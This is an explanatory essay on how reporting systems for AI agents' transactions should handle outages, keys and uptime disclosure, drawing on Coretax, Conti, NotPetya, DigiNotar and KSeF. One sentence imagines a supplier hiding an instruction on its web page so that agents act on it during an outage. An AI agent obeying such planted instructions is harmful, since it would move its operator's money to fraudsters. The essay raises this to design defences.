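On 1 January 2025 Indonesia's tax authority replaced many older systems with a single one, Coretax, which had cost more than 1.2 trillion rupiah (about $75 million). Software faults kept users from logging in, obtaining digital certificates or issuing VAT invoices. By late on 9 January firms had created about 845,000 invoices, but Coretax had validated only about 236,000 of them. Net tax revenue in January was about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier, though other causes, including a later payment date for VAT, contributed. The authority waived penalties for late filing and in February let VAT-registered firms go back to the old invoicing program. It could do so because the old program still worked, which is a strong argument for running old and new systems side by side for some months.

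In April 2022 the ransomware group Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry, stole hundreds of gigabytes of data and demanded $10 million. The government refused to pay. The ministry shut down its tax and customs platforms, customs officers switched to paper and email, and goods piled up at the ports. In May the new president declared a national emergency. The tax platform came back in mid-June and the customs platform later that month. Meanwhile Conti published most of what it had stolen. An attack on a central database of agents' records could likewise stop transactions and expose the private information in them.

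In 2017, hackers attacked firms in Ukraine through M.E.Doc, a program many businesses there used to prepare and file tax documents. They took control of its update server and, from April, added a backdoor to several updates. The backdoor read each firm's registration number, so the hackers could tell whose computers they had reached. On 27 June they used it to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but made recovery practically impossible. It spread through company networks to firms such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The US and UK governments blamed the Russian military.

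If a regulator required every operator to install the same reporting software, one bad update could reach all of them. The regulator could limit the damage by publishing a record format and letting operators choose among several programs. Because the reporting software runs beside a gateway that can make payments, it should also have no access to the keys that authorize them. An attacker who controlled the software could then falsify or block reports, but would need a second break-in to move money.

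France's system, which started in September 2026, has had at least one reported delay. On 1 November the e-invoicing company Pagero said that documents were reaching the public portal late because of a storage problem at the tax authority, according to Pingoru's *Investigating delivery delays to French Tax Authority (PPF)* (2026). Pagero classed the incident as minor. This is one company's account from the first minutes of the delay, so the cause and length are uncertain. Sellers' and buyers' platforms exchange invoices directly, so such a delay should hold up the tax administration's data but not the invoices.

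### Should transactions wait?

A clearance system for agents needs a rule for when the authority's system doesn't respond. Either transactions wait, or they go ahead and operators send the records later.

If agents must wait to transact while the authority's system is down, anyone who can take it down can stop every operator's reportable transactions at once. That would appeal to a hostile state, and to an extortionist, because the pressure on the government to pay would grow as the outage continued. A trader who knew that rival agents could not sell might profit from a falling market. Even without an attack, an operator short of cash could pay its suppliers late and blame the authority.

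If transactions go ahead during an outage, fraudsters can exploit it. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction on its web page and use it only when nobody was checking payments, or pay someone to cause an outage by flooding the authority's servers with traffic. An operator could also pretend that its own connection had failed. Poland can let firms choose offline24 because the tax isn't due until later and the invoice still arrives. Giving the same choice to an agent about to send a million people's records abroad would in effect let it skip the approval.

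Card payments offer a compromise. When a customer's bank is unreachable, the card network can approve a purchase on its behalf, within limits that the bank has set. During a reporting outage, banks could similarly approve agents' payments to suppliers that the operator has paid before, up to a fixed total per operator. If the total were $50,000, the factory could still buy its pump, and a criminal who had taken over the agents of 100 operators could get at most $5 million past the authority before the system recovered. Payments to new suppliers would wait or go to a person at the bank. Bulk transfers of personal data to a new recipient should always wait. Banks should use this route only when the authority or an independent monitor has confirmed an outage, so that operators cannot declare one themselves.

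Real-time reporting avoids this choice. But the authority can't notice a repeated mistake while its system is down, so operators would still need their own limits.

### The arithmetic of downtime

Suppliers of computer services often promise 99.9 per cent availability, which allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year. In that time, an operator whose agents make 1,000 reportable transactions an hour would have 8,760 of them held or unreported.

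| Availability | Time down per year | Transactions affected at 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 87,600 |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 8,760 |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 876 |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes | 88 |

Approval may also depend on several services in a row. If the login service, the authority's checks and the operator's connection are each available 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are available at once only 99.7 per cent of the time (0.999³), and yearly downtime rises to about 26 hours. Poland's ministry could vouch for its own servers, but approval also depended on the login service.

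An annual total also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Downtime of 8.76 hours could be a single outage lasting a whole working day, or more than 500 one-minute outages that would each hold up about 17 transactions and that operators might hardly notice.

Slow approvals can do as much harm as outages. An agent that makes 1,000 transactions an hour, one at a time, takes 3.6 seconds for each. If it also had to wait 3.6 seconds for each approval, it would complete only 500 an hour. With a five-minute wait, which SdI's rules would easily allow, it would complete about 12. Running purchases in parallel would restore the original rate, but about 83 would be waiting for approval at any moment, and their prices might change in the meantime. Approvals should therefore expire quickly, and the gateway should check the price again before paying.

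After an outage, the authority has to deal with the backlog as well as new transactions:

time to clear the backlog = length of outage × normal load ÷ spare capacity.

Suppose the authority can process 1,250 of this operator's transactions an hour, 250 more than the operator usually sends. An outage of 8.76 hours creates a backlog of 8,760 transactions, which takes 8,760 ÷ 250, or about 35 hours, to clear. If the authority processes the queue in order, a transaction that arrives just as the system restarts waits about seven hours. With capacity for 2,000 an hour, the backlog would clear in under nine hours. Spare capacity sits idle most of the time, so a budget office could easily decide to cut it.

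When the system restarts, every operator's software will try to send its records at once and may crash the system again. Each gateway should wait for a random time before retrying and reuse the original record number. A gateway that gets no answer can't tell whether the record or only the reply was lost, and if it treats the retry as a new purchase, it may pay for the pump twice. Poland's phantom invoices raised the same problem on paper.

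Under real-time reporting, the authority could process new records before the backlog. It would then notice mistakes that agents were still making before those that had already ended.

### Keys and copies

A scheme that covered thousands of operators would include many with poor security, and they would most need to protect their signing keys. In KSeF, the user's browser creates the secret key and saves it on the user's own device, according to Ministerstwo Finansów's *Odpowiedź na Interpelację nr 15590* (2026). KSeF has no copy, so a thief who broke into it would not find the firms' keys there. But nobody can restore a lost key or its password, so the user has to revoke the matching certificate and get a new one, usually within seconds. By 17 March 2026 users had created 1,967,609 certificates and revoked 257,069, about 13 per cent. The ministry does not know how many users had lost their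 passwords, and the figure does not show how many keys were stolen. Operators of agents would need to keep a spare key, because they could not replace one lost during an outage.

When a stolen key is revoked, the authority must decide which signatures made with it still count. In Poland, a signature made before the revocation generally remains valid, according to the Ministry of Finance. A thief with an agent's key could exploit this by backdating a false record and claiming that it was sent late because the agent was offline. The authority should accept a late record signed with a revoked key only if an outside timestamp proves that the record existed before the revocation.

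Under clearance, the authority's own key would be the most valuable target, because a thief could use it to approve any payment. Something similar happened in the Netherlands in 2011, when a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites, and created hundreds of false ones. The Dutch government had to replace certificates across its own sites, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. The authority should keep its key in tamper-resistant hardware that several officials must unlock together. It should also publish a list of the hashes of everything it has approved. Banks could then refuse any approval not on the list, so a thief would also have to alter the list, where the public could see the change.

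Running several copies of the system protects it only against failures that don't affect every copy at once. If two servers are each available 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down for only about half a minute a year. But two servers that run the same faulty software will fail together, as will two that depend on the same login. Poland's finance ministry says it built KSeF, the national e-invoicing system, with duplicate components and no single point of failure, but this did not help people who could not log in through the Trusted Profile.

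Ransomware can also spread from one connected copy to the next. When NotPetya hit Maersk, it wiped the servers that control access to the company's network almost everywhere. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut happened to have disconnected it, and Maersk rebuilt the network from it. A regulator needs to keep at least one copy of its records disconnected from the network, and should practise restoring the system from that copy. PKF Polska notes that nobody has yet been able to test all of Poland's emergency procedures on a larger scale.

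### Publishing uptime

A member of the Polish parliament asked the finance ministry for KSeF's availability in February as a percentage, and for monthly statistics. Ministerstwo Finansów's *Interpelacja nr 15699* (2026) replies that the ministry could not provide these figures because there had been no failures or interruptions, which would mean that availability was 100 per cent. The same reply reports 46,016 calls to the tax administration's hotline about technical problems that month, of which staff answered 39,983, and 32,182 technical questions by email. Login was among the main subjects. The calls show that many users were having difficulty, but they don't prove that KSeF failed, because some callers had only forgotten a password or set the wrong time zone.

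A law on agents' records should not let the regulator decide what counts as a failure, because declaring one embarrasses the regulator and suspends its own rules. An independent body could submit test records every minute from several networks, logging in the same way as a small operator. The regulator would have to publish the results each month, including failed logins, the time taken to answer the slowest 1 per cent of records and the time needed to clear any backlog. EU banks already publish quarterly statistics on how well their connections for other payment companies work. The test results could also be used to switch the offline mode on and off, and to judge afterwards whether an operator that missed a deadline had a good excuse.
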